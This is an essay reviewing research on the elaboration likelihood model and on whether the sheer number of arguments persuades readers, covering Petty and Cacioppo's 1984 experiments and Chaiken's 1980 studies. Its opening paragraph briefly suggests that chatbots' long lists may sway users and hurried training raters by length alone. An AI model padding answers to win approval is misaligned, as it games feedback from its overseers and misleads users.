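# The number of arguments as a persuasion cue, from the elaboration likelihood model to AI answers

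## How the elaboration likelihood model treats the number of arguments

In 1984 the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo reported that readers with little at stake in a proposal agreed with it more after reading nine arguments than after three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. For readers with a personal stake, the effect of extra arguments depended on their quality. Chatbots now often answer in long lists of points, which may win over users, and the hurried raters who score AI answers for training, in the same way.

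### Two routes to a changed opinion

Petty and Cacioppo developed their theory, the elaboration likelihood model (ELM), in the late 1970s, when researchers had plenty of data on persuasion but agreed on little. An expert speaker, for example, made a message more persuasive in some experiments, made no difference in others and made it less persuasive in a few. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) attributed much of this inconsistency to differences in how hard the audience was thinking.

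The model's key term, elaboration, means how carefully a person thinks about the arguments relevant to an issue. A reader who elaborates does more than understand or remember a message. They also check each argument against what they already know and produce thoughts that were not in the text.

The model has seven postulates and starts from the assumption that people want to hold correct opinions but vary in how much thought they are willing or able to give. O'Keefe describes the main influences on this in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*. People are more willing to think about a message if the topic affects them or if they enjoy thinking. They are better able to think it through if they already know about the topic and are not distracted.

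When readers are both willing and able to examine the arguments, persuasion tends to follow what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, in which it depends on how good readers judge the arguments to be. When either willingness or ability is low, opinions can still change by the peripheral route, through a peripheral cue. This is a feature, such as an attractive speaker or an expert's title, that changes agreement without the reader examining the arguments.

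Petty and Cacioppo compare the two routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. The student who has studied works out each answer from what she knows of the subject, while the one who hasn't relies on rules of thumb, such as that "a" is seldom the right answer or that "c" has already come up twice. The unprepared student may be thinking quite hard, but about exams in general rather than the question itself.

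Most real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. According to the model's sixth postulate, cues matter relatively more as people scrutinise arguments less. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that the quality of the arguments was the main influence on attitudes when the issue was personally relevant, and the source's expertise was the main influence when it was not. O'Keefe cautions that the postulate is only about relative weight. Argument quality and source expertise can each still make some difference to both careful and careless readers.

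According to the model's seventh postulate, opinions that people form by weighing arguments last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better than opinions that rest on a cue. If a long list of reasons persuades by its length alone, its effect should therefore fade fairly quickly unless something renews it.

Experimenters cannot set elaboration directly, so they vary involvement, meaning how much the issue matters to the reader personally. In a typical study, they tell some students that a proposed exam would apply to them and others that it would start only after they had graduated.

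Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished two forms of involvement, caring about a topic and expecting one's stated opinion to have consequences. A juror, for example, may have no interest in a dispute but still have good reason to think carefully about the verdict. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, examines involvement that bears on people's ability to get outcomes they want. It notes that most theorists expect this kind of involvement to produce relatively unbiased thinking, but that the studies testing this have given somewhat unstable results.

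### Three jobs for a list of reasons

The third postulate matters most for the number of arguments. According to this postulate, any variable can affect persuasion in three ways: as an argument, as a peripheral cue, or by changing how much people think about the issue or the direction of their thinking. The number of arguments can work in all three ways.

A reader who weighs nine good reasons has more information than one who weighs three, and may sensibly end up more convinced. In the ELM, an argument is any information in a message that helps a particular person judge the merits of the case as they see them, so what counts as an argument varies from reader to reader.

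The number of arguments can also work as a cue. A reader who has examined none of the arguments may notice how many there are and conclude, by the more-is-better rule, that the position is probably right. Pozharliev (2025), in *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm-Generated Content Effectiveness*, draws the same contrast between giving people more to consider and triggering a simple heuristic, which the 1984 article phrased as "the more arguments, the better". In their flow chart of the model, Petty and Cacioppo list the number of arguments as an example of a peripheral cue, along with attractive and expert sources.

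They also give an example in which one list can persuade some readers by its content and others by its length. An invented cigarette advertisement shows a couple on horseback in the mountains, above a headline promising 20 reasons why "Calboros" are best and a list of twenty statements. Smokers over fifty, who in this example care about their health, might study the statements and change their minds if the health claims were convincing. Teenagers who do not smoke might not study them, but might still like the brand more for a while because there seemed to be so many reasons to choose it. The role of the scenery also depends on the reader, since it is a pleasant backdrop for older non-smokers but relevant product information for teenage smokers who care about image.

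The remaining possibility is that the number of arguments changes how readers think about them. Readers might take a long list as a sign that the question deserves attention, and so look harder and notice both the strengths of good arguments and the flaws in bad ones. A long list might equally tire them, so that they notice less of either. The model also allows for biased thinking. For example, a reader who sees "twenty reasons" in a headline may expect a good case and read each reason charitably.

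Because the model allows one variable to work in three ways, almost any result can seem to support it once the data are in. A claim that the number of arguments acts as a cue is worth testing only if researchers say beforehand what effect a cue would have, and for that they need arguments of known quality.

### How researchers make arguments strong or weak

"Strong" and "weak" have a technical meaning in this research. Researchers usually begin by writing many arguments and asking people like their eventual participants to rate how persuasive each one is. They put the best-rated arguments into one message and the worst-rated into another. They then ask a new group to read one of the messages, think about it carefully, and write down whatever thoughts come to mind (thought listing). The message counts as strong if most of the thoughts favour the proposal and weak if most go against it.

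Petty and Cacioppo often used a proposal that university seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam. One strong argument was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it adopted the exams. One weak argument was that requiring the exams of graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination.

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, built their messages similarly, around a graduate student's case against preserving the environment. Their strong arguments drew on facts from credible sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. Their weak ones relied on support such as the opinions of a friend's father, who sat on the board of a Detroit car company. Pretest readers found the two sets about equally easy to understand, which matters because a confusing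 argument could fail regardless of its merits.

Wood and colleagues also used thought listing in the main experiment. They gave participants two and a half minutes to list their thoughts, and coders then sorted the comments by topic and as positive, negative or neutral. They coded "The guy was a jerk" as a negative thought about the speaker and "I didn't believe his claims about unemployment" as a negative thought about the content.

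Defining argument quality by its effects makes part of the theory close to circular. If a strong argument is one that careful readers respond to favourably, then strong arguments will of course persuade careful readers. *A Normative And Empirical Approach (2002)* relays O'Keefe's remark that reporting this as a finding is rather like reporting that bachelors turn out to be unmarried. The objection also weakens some of the model's apparent support. O'Keefe cites four papers from the early 1980s, all co-authored by Petty and Cacioppo, for the claim that argument quality sways people who are thinking hard. If the researchers chose their arguments by pretesting them on careful readers, that result was partly built in.

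The prediction about uninvolved readers does not have this problem, because the pretest does not guarantee that nine weak arguments will persuade them more than three would.

The definition also leaves unclear what makes a weak argument weak. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports an experiment whose results suggest that earlier ELM studies had mixed up argument strength and argument valence. Roughly, an argument may fail because it does not establish its point, or because the point is unwelcome. For example, Wood and colleagues used the weak argument that the country needed coal to solve the energy crisis, even though burning it would make the air dirtier. A careful reader could believe all of that and become more supportive of preserving the environment. So if nine weak arguments put careful readers off, the reason may be that the points are unwelcome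 rather than that the reasoning is poor.

### The pattern that would identify a cue

Suppose an experiment varies involvement, argument quality and the number of arguments. If the number of arguments works as a peripheral cue, more arguments should raise agreement among uninvolved readers whether the arguments are strong or weak. Among involved readers, additional strong arguments should raise agreement and additional weak ones should lower it.

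The weak messages are the better test of whether readers were counting arguments. When nine weak arguments persuade readers more than three do, the content is an unlikely explanation, because careful readers in the pretest mostly reacted against it. Nine strong arguments could beat three because readers counted them or because the content convinced them, and the result would look the same. In a short account of the 1984 study, the Rotman School of Management attributes the result for uninvolved students to "a simple more-is-better heuristic".

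The formula below illustrates how one model can produce both halves of the pattern. The formula is not Petty and Cacioppo's, and nobody has fitted it to data.

attitude = w·q·n + (1 − w)·0.5·n

Here n is the number of arguments and q is their quality, +1 for strong and −1 for weak. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the reader elaborates. The left-hand term is the effect of thinking about the arguments, which can be positive or negative. The right-hand term is the effect of the cue, which adds half a point per argument, whatever its quality.

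| Reader | 3 strong | 9 strong | 3 weak | 9 weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low elaboration (w = 0.1) | 1.65 | 4.95 | 1.05 | 3.15 |
| High elaboration (w = 0.9) | 2.85 | 8.55 | −2.55 | −7.65 |

For a reader who barely elaborates, going from three arguments to nine triples the score, from 1.65 to 4.95 with strong arguments and from 1.05 to 3.15 with weak ones. For a careful reader, the score rises from 2.85 to 8.55 with strong arguments but falls from −2.55 to −7.65 with weak ones. Argument quality still makes a small difference at low elaboration, as one would expect from O'Keefe's caution about relative weight.

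In this formula, one more weak argument changes the score by 0.5 − 1.5w, which is zero when w is one third. Adding weak arguments therefore raises the score when elaboration is below that level and lowers it when elaboration is above it. The exact threshold isn't meaningful, because it follows from the arbitrary half-point credit. More generally, an experiment whose "low involvement" readers were in fact moderately attentive could find that extra weak arguments made no difference, even if readers were using the more-is-better rule. Such a null result is hard to interpret without some check on how much people were thinking.

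The results for involved readers are ambiguous in a different way. Extra arguments could widen the gap between strong and weak messages because careful readers have more material to judge, or because a longer list makes them think harder about all of it. Attitude scores alone cannot separate these explanations, so researchers also need a measure of thinking, such as the thoughts people list or their reading time, which Chaiken had experimenters record covertly.

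### A neighbouring theory, and the problem of length

Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model overlaps with much of the elaboration likelihood model. In her model, people either examine a message's content (systematic processing) or apply simple rules learned from experience (heuristic processing). Chaiken argues that these rules save effort but lead to more mistakes, so people should turn to the arguments when being right matters.

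The heuristic route is narrower than the ELM's peripheral route. Wood and colleagues point out that the peripheral route also includes conditioning, in which a pleasant or unpleasant experience becomes associated with an idea without the person applying any rule. The rule that more arguments are better fits both models.

The theories differ more on whether counting arguments and thinking about them compete. The ELM treats the two as a tradeoff, which is why the cue's weight in the formula shrinks as w grows. O'Keefe notes that the heuristic-systematic model allows both processes to operate at once, and their effects may add up or interact. If the careful reader with w = 0.9 kept the full half-point credit for every argument, nine weak arguments would score −3.6 instead of −7.65, and nine strong ones would score 12.6 instead of 8.55. On this view, even an attentive reader may give a position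 some credit for the number of arguments behind it.

Chaiken (1980) treated the amount of argumentation as part of the message content rather than as a cue, and so predicted that it would matter to involved readers and not to uninvolved ones. Treating the number of arguments as a cue leads to nearly the opposite prediction for people with little at stake. Both predictions are reasonable, because the number of arguments is part of the content, but readers can sometimes notice it without reading the arguments.

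Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue for a single route to persuasion. They treat cues and arguments alike as evidence from which people draw conclusions. Pierro, Mannetti and colleagues (2005), in *Informational length and order of presentation as determinants of persuasion*, examined how earlier experiments had presented cues and arguments. They proposed that the two differed importantly in how hard they were to process and where they came in the sequence. A researcher who compares an easy cue with a difficult argument may therefore be measuring the effect of difficulty.

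The most obvious complication with the number of arguments is length. Nine arguments normally take more words than three, so a reader who believes that long messages are good will behave just like one who believes that many reasons make a good case. Wood and colleagues describe the first belief as a rule that "length implies strength", which people could learn if the compelling messages they meet tend to be longer and more detailed. They cited the 1984 result in support, although that result came from varying the number of arguments. A reader who is skimming may have little except a message's length to judge how many arguments it contains, unless the message numbers them or announces them in a headline.

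Researchers can separate the effect of the number of arguments from the effect of message length by varying one and holding the other constant. Wood and colleagues varied length by writing the same three arguments in a short and a long version. Varying the number of arguments at a fixed length is harder, because fitting nine arguments into the space of three leaves each with a third of the words, and an argument that has lost its evidence may no longer be strong.

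## Jury and interview experiments, 1974 to 1980

Psychologists were already varying the number of arguments in the 1970s. Calder, Insko and Yandell (1974) had participants imagine that they were jurors, read arguments from the prosecution and the defence, and rate how guilty the defendant was. Each side gave one, four or seven arguments. The more arguments the prosecution gave, the guiltier participants found the defendant, and extra defence arguments pushed the ratings the other way, according to Catapano, in *15 reasons you should read this article!*

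According to Stiff (1985), in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Calder and colleagues wanted to know how attitudes depend on the information people receive and what part thinking and memory play. Some psychologists of the period thought that a message persuades mainly by prompting people to think of their own arguments, while others thought that people combine the arguments they read into an overall judgement. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) placed both ideas under the central route. On either account, a juror who reads seven prosecution arguments should have more incriminating thoughts than one who reads a single argument.

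But a juror who only noticed that one side had seven arguments and the other had one would lean the same way, so guilt ratings alone can't show whether jurors weighed the arguments or counted them. A trial makes it easy to compare the numbers because jurors see both sides' arguments.

The study also didn't compare people who cared about the verdict with people who didn't. Stiff pooled 31 estimates of how supporting information affects attitudes, and classed the imaginary jurors as highly involved because judging a case seemed more absorbing than the usual laboratory task. If they were highly involved, the jury result is unsurprising, since almost any theory would predict that attentive people respond to additional reasonable arguments, and the dispute is about readers with little at stake.

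### Six arguments or two from a university administrator

Chaiken compared the two kinds of reader directly. The first of two experiments in the 1980 article began with 207 undergraduates at the University of Massachusetts, who thought they had signed up for a two-session study of opinions and group discussions. Chaiken dropped nine who were suspicious or doubted the cover story and 15 others, most of whom had missed the follow-up, leaving 183.

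Students were told that at the second session they would be interviewed about an assigned topic, either sleep habits or a change to the university calendar, and then discuss it in a group. That session never took place. They then read an interview with a university administrator, supposedly as an example of what their own would be like. The administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch from two semesters to three terms. Highly involved students read about the topic they expected to discuss, and the others read about the other topic.

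Early in the interview, the administrator called undergraduates either responsible and mature or irresponsible and immature. He then gave either six arguments or two. Chaiken drew the two at random from the same six, so the arguments in the short version should have been about as good, on average, as those in the long one. But the long version also took more time to read, so the number of arguments increased along with the length of the message.

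Chaiken measured opinion change on a 15-point scale, relative to the average opinion of students who had read about the other topic. About ten days later, an experimenter pretending to conduct a campus opinion survey telephoned the students and asked about the same issues. The table gives the average change towards the administrator's position. Each cell contains 20 to 26 students.

| Reader and speaker | Six arguments, at once | Two arguments, at once | Six arguments, ten days later | Two arguments, ten days later |
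|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involved, likable speaker | 2.79 | 2.20 | 3.02 | 2.48 |
| Involved, unlikable speaker | 3.28 | 0.48 | 2.15 | 0.94 |
| Uninvolved, likable speaker | 3.16 | 1.98 | 2.53 | 0.70 |
| Uninvolved, unlikable speaker | 1.41 | 0.95 | 1.54 | 0.47 |

Across all readers, six arguments changed opinions more than two did (2.67 points versus 1.47; F = 6.14, p < .05). F compares the difference between groups with the spread within them, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect. The likable speaker also changed opinions more than the unlikable one did (2.54 versus 1.51; F = 4.16, p < .05).

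Chaiken predicted that the number of arguments would affect involved readers and the speaker's likability would affect uninvolved ones, and the planned tests supported this. Involved readers changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two (F = 4.62, p < .05), while the speaker's likability made no reliable difference to them (F < 1). Uninvolved readers responded to likability (F = 3.92, p < .05) but not reliably to the number of arguments (F = 1.48). Their apparent indifference to the number of arguments conflicts with Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 result.

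The conflict is less sharp in the averages than in the tests. Averaged over the two speakers, six arguments moved uninvolved readers about 0.8 points further than two did, and involved readers 1.7 points further. Both differences are in the direction that a more-is-better rule predicts. The gap between them, tested as an interaction, was not significant (p = .24), so Chaiken did not show that involvement changed the effect of number. The corresponding interaction for likability was not significant either (p = .25). Chaiken acknowledged that the differences between involved and uninvolved readers were "statistically weak on an overall basis".

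The result for involved readers also depends heavily on one condition, in which an unlikable speaker who had insulted them offered two arguments. Those readers barely changed their opinions, which largely explains why four extra arguments added 2.80 points with the unlikable speaker but only 0.59 with the likable one. Involved readers may therefore have ignored likability only when they had enough arguments to consider. The three-way interaction that would support this reading was marginal (p < .10). The main variables also had a stronger effect on opinions about the calendar than about sleep.

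At the follow-up, the pattern for number of arguments had reversed. Uninvolved readers who had seen six arguments were 1.45 points ahead of those who had seen two, while the gap among involved readers had shrunk to 0.88. Chaiken did not report a separate test of this reversal, so it may be noise. Still, it fits poorly with the conclusion that uninvolved readers took nothing from the additional arguments.

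Chaiken used the follow-up to test whether opinions that rested on the speaker would fade. Among uninvolved readers of the likable speaker, average opinion change fell from 2.59 points to 1.65 (p < .01). Involved readers' opinions stayed fairly stable with either speaker. This fits the idea that opinions last longer when people have reasons for them, although uninvolved readers of the unlikable speaker had hardly changed their opinions to begin with, so there was little change to fade.

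### What the readers remembered and thought

Recall and reading time suggest that expecting a discussion made students read more carefully. Involved students recalled 2.40 arguments on average and uninvolved students 1.98 (p < .005), and the gap was widest when there were six arguments. Involved students also spent longer reading (p < .005) and wrote relatively more thoughts about the message than about the speaker, though that last difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .06).

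Readers of six arguments recalled an average of 2.81, less than half, while readers of two recalled 1.56, over three quarters (F = 76.18, p < .001). Even so, the six-argument readers read for longer (p < .001), wrote relatively more thoughts about the message (p < .005), rated the topic as more important (p < .001) and reported putting more effort into reading (p < .05). The additional arguments may therefore have made people think harder as well as giving them more to think about, so the number of arguments is a poor measure of content alone.

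Among involved readers, those who wrote more favourable thoughts about the message changed their opinions more (r = .41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and those who wrote more unfavourable ones changed less (r = −.32). The relationships were weaker among uninvolved readers, at .20 and −.16. But the students gave their opinions before listing their thoughts, so some may have been justifying a position they had already taken.

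Chaiken found less evidence that uninvolved readers were using the supposed shortcut, a rule such as "people generally agree with people they like". The administrator who praised undergraduates also came across as more expert, trustworthy and unbiased. In a regression that held the other factors constant, perceived expertise predicted opinion change among uninvolved readers, but attractiveness did not. Chaiken concluded that if these readers relied on a rule, it was probably one about expertise.

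### Five arguments against a likable speaker

For the second experiment, Chaiken asked students in an introductory psychology course at the University of Toronto to stay after class one evening, and 80 did. They read a speech by an administrator who had moved from the University of British Columbia and either praised Toronto's students, faculty and city or criticized them. The speech again proposed a three-term calendar. This time Chaiken varied involvement by telling some students that the change, if approved, would come in 1981 and others that it would not come until 1985.

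The likable speaker always gave one argument and the unlikable speaker always gave five, so the experiment did not test every combination of speaker and number of arguments. Among students for whom the change was distant, the likable speaker with one argument produced 4.68 points of opinion change and the unlikable speaker with five produced 2.18 (F = 4.52, p < .05). Among students who might face the change soon, the unlikable speaker with five arguments produced slightly more opinion change, 3.73 points against 2.78, but the difference was not significant. The interaction was significant (F = 4.30, p < .05), which makes this stronger evidence than the first experiment that involvement altered what persuaded people.

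We can learn little from Chaiken's result about the effect of the number of arguments, because the number never varied independently of the speaker's likability. Suppose that, for students with little at stake, a likable speaker is worth L points more than an unlikable one, five arguments are worth N points more than one, and the two effects add. The result implies only that L − N is 2.5. This is consistent with N = 0, where likability is worth 2.5 points and the students ignored the number of arguments, but also with N = 2, where likability is worth 4.5 points and the students responded quite strongly to the number.

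Chaiken also asked students how far they typically agreed with people they liked. Involved students who had read one argument from the likable speaker reported the most agreement on average, although under the theory uninvolved students should have used this rule more. Chaiken tentatively suggested that one argument gave these careful readers too little to judge by, so they relied on the speaker instead. The same explanation would fit the first experiment, where the unlikable speaker did worst among involved readers when he gave only two arguments.

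### Can the more-is-better rule survive this result?

Petty and colleagues called Chaiken's data "highly suggestive" but objected that the number of arguments can itself work as a cue, because readers may simply want to be on the side with more arguments. They applied this objection even to Chaiken's involved readers, whose response to six arguments had seemed to show careful thinking. They proposed instead that the source and the number of arguments had both served as cues, with the source stronger at low involvement and the number of arguments stronger at high involvement.

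That is a fair criticism of Chaiken's design, but it is less convincing as an account of what involved readers did. They remembered more of the arguments, and their opinions tracked their thoughts about the message more closely. If they were just counting arguments, both findings would have to be incidental. Counting also fits poorly with the elaboration likelihood model, in which cues matter less when people think harder. The argument about uninvolved readers is more plausible, because they may not have needed to count if they had a vivid source cue.

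Petty and Cacioppo wrote in 1984, in a passage that Stiff quotes, that readers who cannot or do not want to think about a message might use the more-is-better rule if "no other salient cues are available". By that standard, Chaiken's experiments were poorly suited to detecting the rule, because every student encountered a speaker who had either flattered or insulted people like them. The cover stories also drew attention to the speaker. Students in the first experiment were reading to see what an interview would be like, and those in the second expected to record their impressions of him. Students would have been more likely to use the rule with an anonymous or neutral speaker, but neither experiment had one.

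The condition makes the claim harder to refute, because whether or not number has an effect, the result can be explained afterward by how salient number was compared with other cues. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure how salient each cue is before they look at its effect on opinions.

Alternatively, the change from two arguments to six may have been too small for uninvolved readers to notice. The 1984 comparison of three with nine added six arguments instead of four, but both comparisons tripled the number. Sample size is a more serious problem. Chaiken's F value for uninvolved readers corresponds to an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. With some 47 uninvolved readers at each number of arguments, an experiment would detect a true effect of that size only about one time in four. Detecting it four times in five would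 take about 250 readers at each number.

Stiff's pooled estimates suggest a small effect of this kind. The average correlation between supporting information and attitudes was .12 at low involvement, .18 at moderate involvement and .30 at high involvement. Chaiken's result for uninvolved readers also converts to about .12. This agreement is limited evidence, because Stiff's pool included Chaiken's experiment and "supporting information" also covered added evidence, more specific data and better arguments. Still, neither estimate suggests that uninvolved readers are wholly indifferent to how much support a message offers.

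Chaiken did not vary argument quality, but that cannot explain why the number of arguments had only a weak effect on uninvolved readers, since a cue should work whatever the quality. The arguments were probably decent, because involved readers responded well to more of them, and a longer list of bad arguments should have put those readers off. If anything, this makes the weak effect on uninvolved readers more puzzling, since even a little attention to decent arguments should have added to any benefit from counting them.

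Uninvolved readers could be counting arguments even if extra arguments sway them less than they sway involved readers. In the illustrative formula given earlier, extra strong arguments sway a reader who barely elaborates, but less than they sway a careful one. Chaiken's uninvolved readers gained about half as much as the involved ones, so the averages do not contradict the more-is-better rule, although the significance tests seem to. Chaiken did not test weak messages, however, and so could not tell whether either group was counting.

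The type of involvement may matter as well. Chaiken's involved students expected to be interviewed and to join a discussion, so they had a practical reason to collect things to say. Six arguments are more useful for that purpose than two, even to someone who doesn't care about the university's calendar. Chaiken chose both topics partly because students in a pilot study had rated them neither important nor unimportant. The manipulation of involvement was also mild. On a 15-point scale where lower numbers meant a stronger wish to be well informed about the topic, involved students averaged 6.24 and uninvolved students 7.05 (p < .06). Some of the uninvolved students may therefore have read with moderate attention.

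Petty and colleagues addressed several of these problems in their 1981 experiment. They varied involvement in the issue by telling 145 students at the University of Missouri that a proposed exam policy might take effect either the following year or in ten years. They also varied the quality of the arguments but gave every message eight, so that students could not judge the proposal by the number of arguments for it. Stiff described this as a replication of Chaiken with "one minor change", but the change meant that the number of arguments no longer varied. By 1985 Wood and colleagues, using Chaiken's own categories, had reclassified a preference for nine arguments over three as heuristic. The evidence for this came from the 1984 experiments, in which Petty and Cacioppo varied both the number and the quality of arguments.

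## The 1984 experiments with three and nine arguments

Petty and Cacioppo published both experiments in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984). They varied both the number and the quality of the arguments, so they could see how people responded to a long list of weak arguments.

### Three exam arguments or nine

In the first experiment, students read a case for requiring university seniors to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The message gave either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, and the students had either a high or a low personal stake in the proposal. There was one group for each of the eight combinations.

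According to Weaver, Hock and Garcia's *“Top 10” reasons* (2014), students with a high stake read that the exams would begin the following year, and the others read that the exams were ten years away. Johnson and Eagly's *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (1989) notes that Petty, Cacioppo and their colleagues also varied involvement in this series of studies by telling students that a change would happen at their own university or at a distant one.

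*Colors, Smiles, and Frowns* (Soldat, 2001) reused the exam arguments and printed them in full. The first strong argument cites a five-year study at Duke University, where since the exams were introduced "the grade point average of undergraduates has increased by 31%", compared with 8% at similar schools without them. Another is that teaching improved wherever universities had tried the exams, because departments look bad when their own students fail. The weak arguments include the earlier comparison with racial discrimination, and others link the exams to more support from parents or to greater anxiety among students.

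Even the strong arguments have weaknesses. On the usual four-point scale, average grades could rise by 31% only if they started at about 3.05 or lower. An average of 2.8 would become 3.67, and a sceptical reader might suspect that Duke had started marking more generously.

Weaver and colleagues summarise the results by comparing two of the messages, one with three strong arguments and one with nine weak ones. The three strong arguments were more persuasive to students with a high stake, and the nine weak ones were more persuasive to students with a low stake.

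In the second result, the longer message had to overcome a disadvantage in quality. Suppose that, for uninvolved students, using nine arguments instead of three adds N points of agreement, using strong arguments instead of weak ones adds Q points, and the two effects are additive. If nine weak arguments produced more agreement than three strong ones, N must be larger than Q. N must therefore be positive, unless uninvolved students preferred the weak arguments. For involved students, Q was larger than N.

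In the illustrative formula given earlier, nine weak arguments are more persuasive than three strong ones only if the weight on careful thinking is below one fifth. If the formula is roughly right, the uninvolved students took in very little of the content.

### What kind of stake the students had

Johnson and Eagly pooled experiments on involvement and found that researchers had used the word for three different things. An issue can relate to people's lasting values, their chances of getting outcomes they want, or the impression they make on others. The exam proposal is an example of the second kind, which Johnson and Eagly call outcome-relevant involvement. A new exam affects whether students get their degrees, but few would have held deep convictions about it beforehand.

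They place Chaiken's first experiment in the third group because the involved students expected an interview and a discussion. People who expect others to judge their opinions may prefer a moderate position that they can defend. They may read closely to prepare for the discussion but still hesitate to change their opinions much, even when the arguments are good.

This helps explain why involved readers might behave differently in the two experiments. It does less to explain why uninvolved readers responded to the number of arguments in 1984 but not reliably in Chaiken's experiment, since neither group expected to defend an opinion on the topic or live with the consequences. The small samples and the likable or insulting speaker in Chaiken's experiment remain better explanations.

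The pooled results also give uneven support to the 1984 findings for involved readers. With outcome-relevant involvement, a higher stake made strong arguments more persuasive, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts. It also made weak arguments less persuasive, but Johnson and Eagly describe this effect as somewhat inconsistent. They compared people with different stakes, not long and short messages, so their results do not directly test whether adding weak arguments backfires. The results do suggest that backfiring is the less dependable part of the pattern.

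Moving the exam ten years away reduces attention, but it also gives students less personal reason to dislike the exam. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* reports a later experiment in which Dutch students read about a similar oral exam. Those who might have to sit it listed fewer positive thoughts than those who would not, and some judged the exam sensible and good but also unwanted and unpleasant. Involved students may therefore have disliked the 1984 proposal more from the start, regardless of its arguments. This complicates comparisons between the involved and uninvolved groups. Comparing nine arguments with three among uninvolved students is safer, because all of them were equally unlikely to face the exam.

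*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* also questions whether the involved students in this research cared very much, and describes a later attempt to give students a greater stake by letting them vote on their own final exam questions.

### Does number help at both levels of quality?

The first experiment is usually summarized as showing that nine arguments persuaded uninvolved students more than three did, whether the arguments were strong or weak. This claim involves two comparisons, one between nine and three strong arguments and one between nine and three weak arguments. A significant average effect of number across the four uninvolved groups would not establish a difference in both comparisons.

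Suppose nine arguments were more persuasive than three by 1.6 points when they were strong and by 0.2 when they were weak. The average advantage would be 0.9 points, which might easily be statistically significant, but nearly all of it would come from the strong messages. Readers who paid a little attention to the content could produce that result without counting the arguments. If the groups were small, a test for an interaction between number and quality might miss the difference between strong and weak messages.

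The separate comparisons can also miss a real effect, because each uses only half of the uninvolved students and is therefore less precise than the average. If the average effect were 2.5 times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the estimate), and more arguments helped equally whether they were strong or weak, each separate effect would be only about 1.8 times its standard error. Researchers usually require about 2, so the effect would be significant on average but not for strong or weak arguments separately.

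Weaver and colleagues describe a comparison in which uninvolved students agreed more after nine weak arguments than after three strong ones. If three strong arguments were at least as persuasive as three weak ones, then nine weak arguments were also more persuasive than three weak ones. This establishes the direction of the difference in the sample, but not how confident we should be that it would recur.

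### Adding weak arguments to strong ones

In the second experiment, Petty and Cacioppo changed the proposal to a tuition increase. Students read three strong arguments for the increase, three weak ones, or all six. The six arguments were the most persuasive at low involvement, but at high involvement they were no more persuasive than the three strong arguments alone.

This design isolates the effect of extra arguments better than the first experiment did. Going from three strong arguments to nine strong ones added good reasons, whereas going from three strong arguments to all six adds only reasons that careful readers had found unconvincing. The six-argument message also contains the same strong arguments as the short one, so its advantage cannot come from a better selection of strong arguments. The change of topic makes it less likely that the result depended on some peculiarity of the exam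 arguments.

The table shows how the messages would score under different ways of judging them, if each strong argument is worth +1 and each weak one −1. The scores are invented, and only scores in the same row can be compared.

| What the reader does | Three strong | Three weak | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the arguments | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Adds up their merits | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Averages their merits | 1 | −1 | 0 |
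| Ignores the weak ones | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The uninvolved students put the six arguments first, and only counting the arguments gives that result. Averaging their strength cannot, however they are scored, because the average of some strong arguments and some weaker ones is always below the average of the strong ones alone.

Adding up the merits could still produce the same result if uninvolved students were lenient. A weak argument that draws objections from a careful reader may look mildly helpful to someone who is skimming. If such a reader gave each strong argument one point and each weak argument half a point, the three strong arguments would score 3, the three weak ones 1.5, and all six together 4.5. The six-argument message would then be the most persuasive even if the reader never counted. Comparing the two short messages can help separate these explanations, because they would be equally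 persuasive if readers only counted, but the strong one would be ahead if readers judged merits leniently. Readers could also do some of both, so a modest lead for the strong message would not rule out counting.

The result for involved students is compatible with all three of the other rows, which differ on whether the weak arguments made the message less persuasive or simply failed to help it. Six arguments did "no better", but a moderate loss could have gone undetected. Weaver and colleagues cite a pilot study from the same 1984 article in which three strong arguments were more persuasive alone than with three weak ones added, which suggests that the weak arguments made the message less persuasive.

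Weaver and colleagues suggest one way the damage might happen. A reader who sees the comparison with racial discrimination may decide that the writer is unreliable, and then doubt even the claim about the national accrediting board. The weak argument would then lower the value of the strong arguments around it, as well as scoring low itself.

They also point out that organisations rarely choose to include specious arguments like this one. Writers who pad a list usually add points that are true and relevant but minor. We cannot tell from Petty and Cacioppo's design how readers respond to that kind of padding. Later studies, including Obermaier and Koch's *The paradox of argument strength*, have examined whether weaker arguments add to stronger ones or dilute them.

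### Were the weak arguments really weak?

Both experiments depend on the difference between strong and weak arguments, which Petty and Cacioppo defined by readers' reactions. O'Keefe's charge of circularity therefore applies here too. If the strong message persuaded careful readers no better than the weak one, researchers would conclude only that they had chosen the wrong arguments, or that the readers had not been careful.

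Petty and Cacioppo wrote that they "have ignored the specific qualities that render some arguments cogent and others specious". They wanted to know when people think hard about a message, and they varied argument quality to find out. If agreement differs greatly between the strong and weak versions, people were probably examining the content, and if it hardly differs, they probably were not. Researchers can use this test without knowing why arguments are strong or weak, as long as careful readers reliably like or dislike them.

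That is a reasonable defence of the method, but accepting it means the experiments did not discover that good reasoning persuades careful people. The objection does not apply to the findings about number, even for careful readers, because the pretest did not guarantee that nine strong arguments would persuade them more than three. The extra arguments might have been redundant or tiresome.

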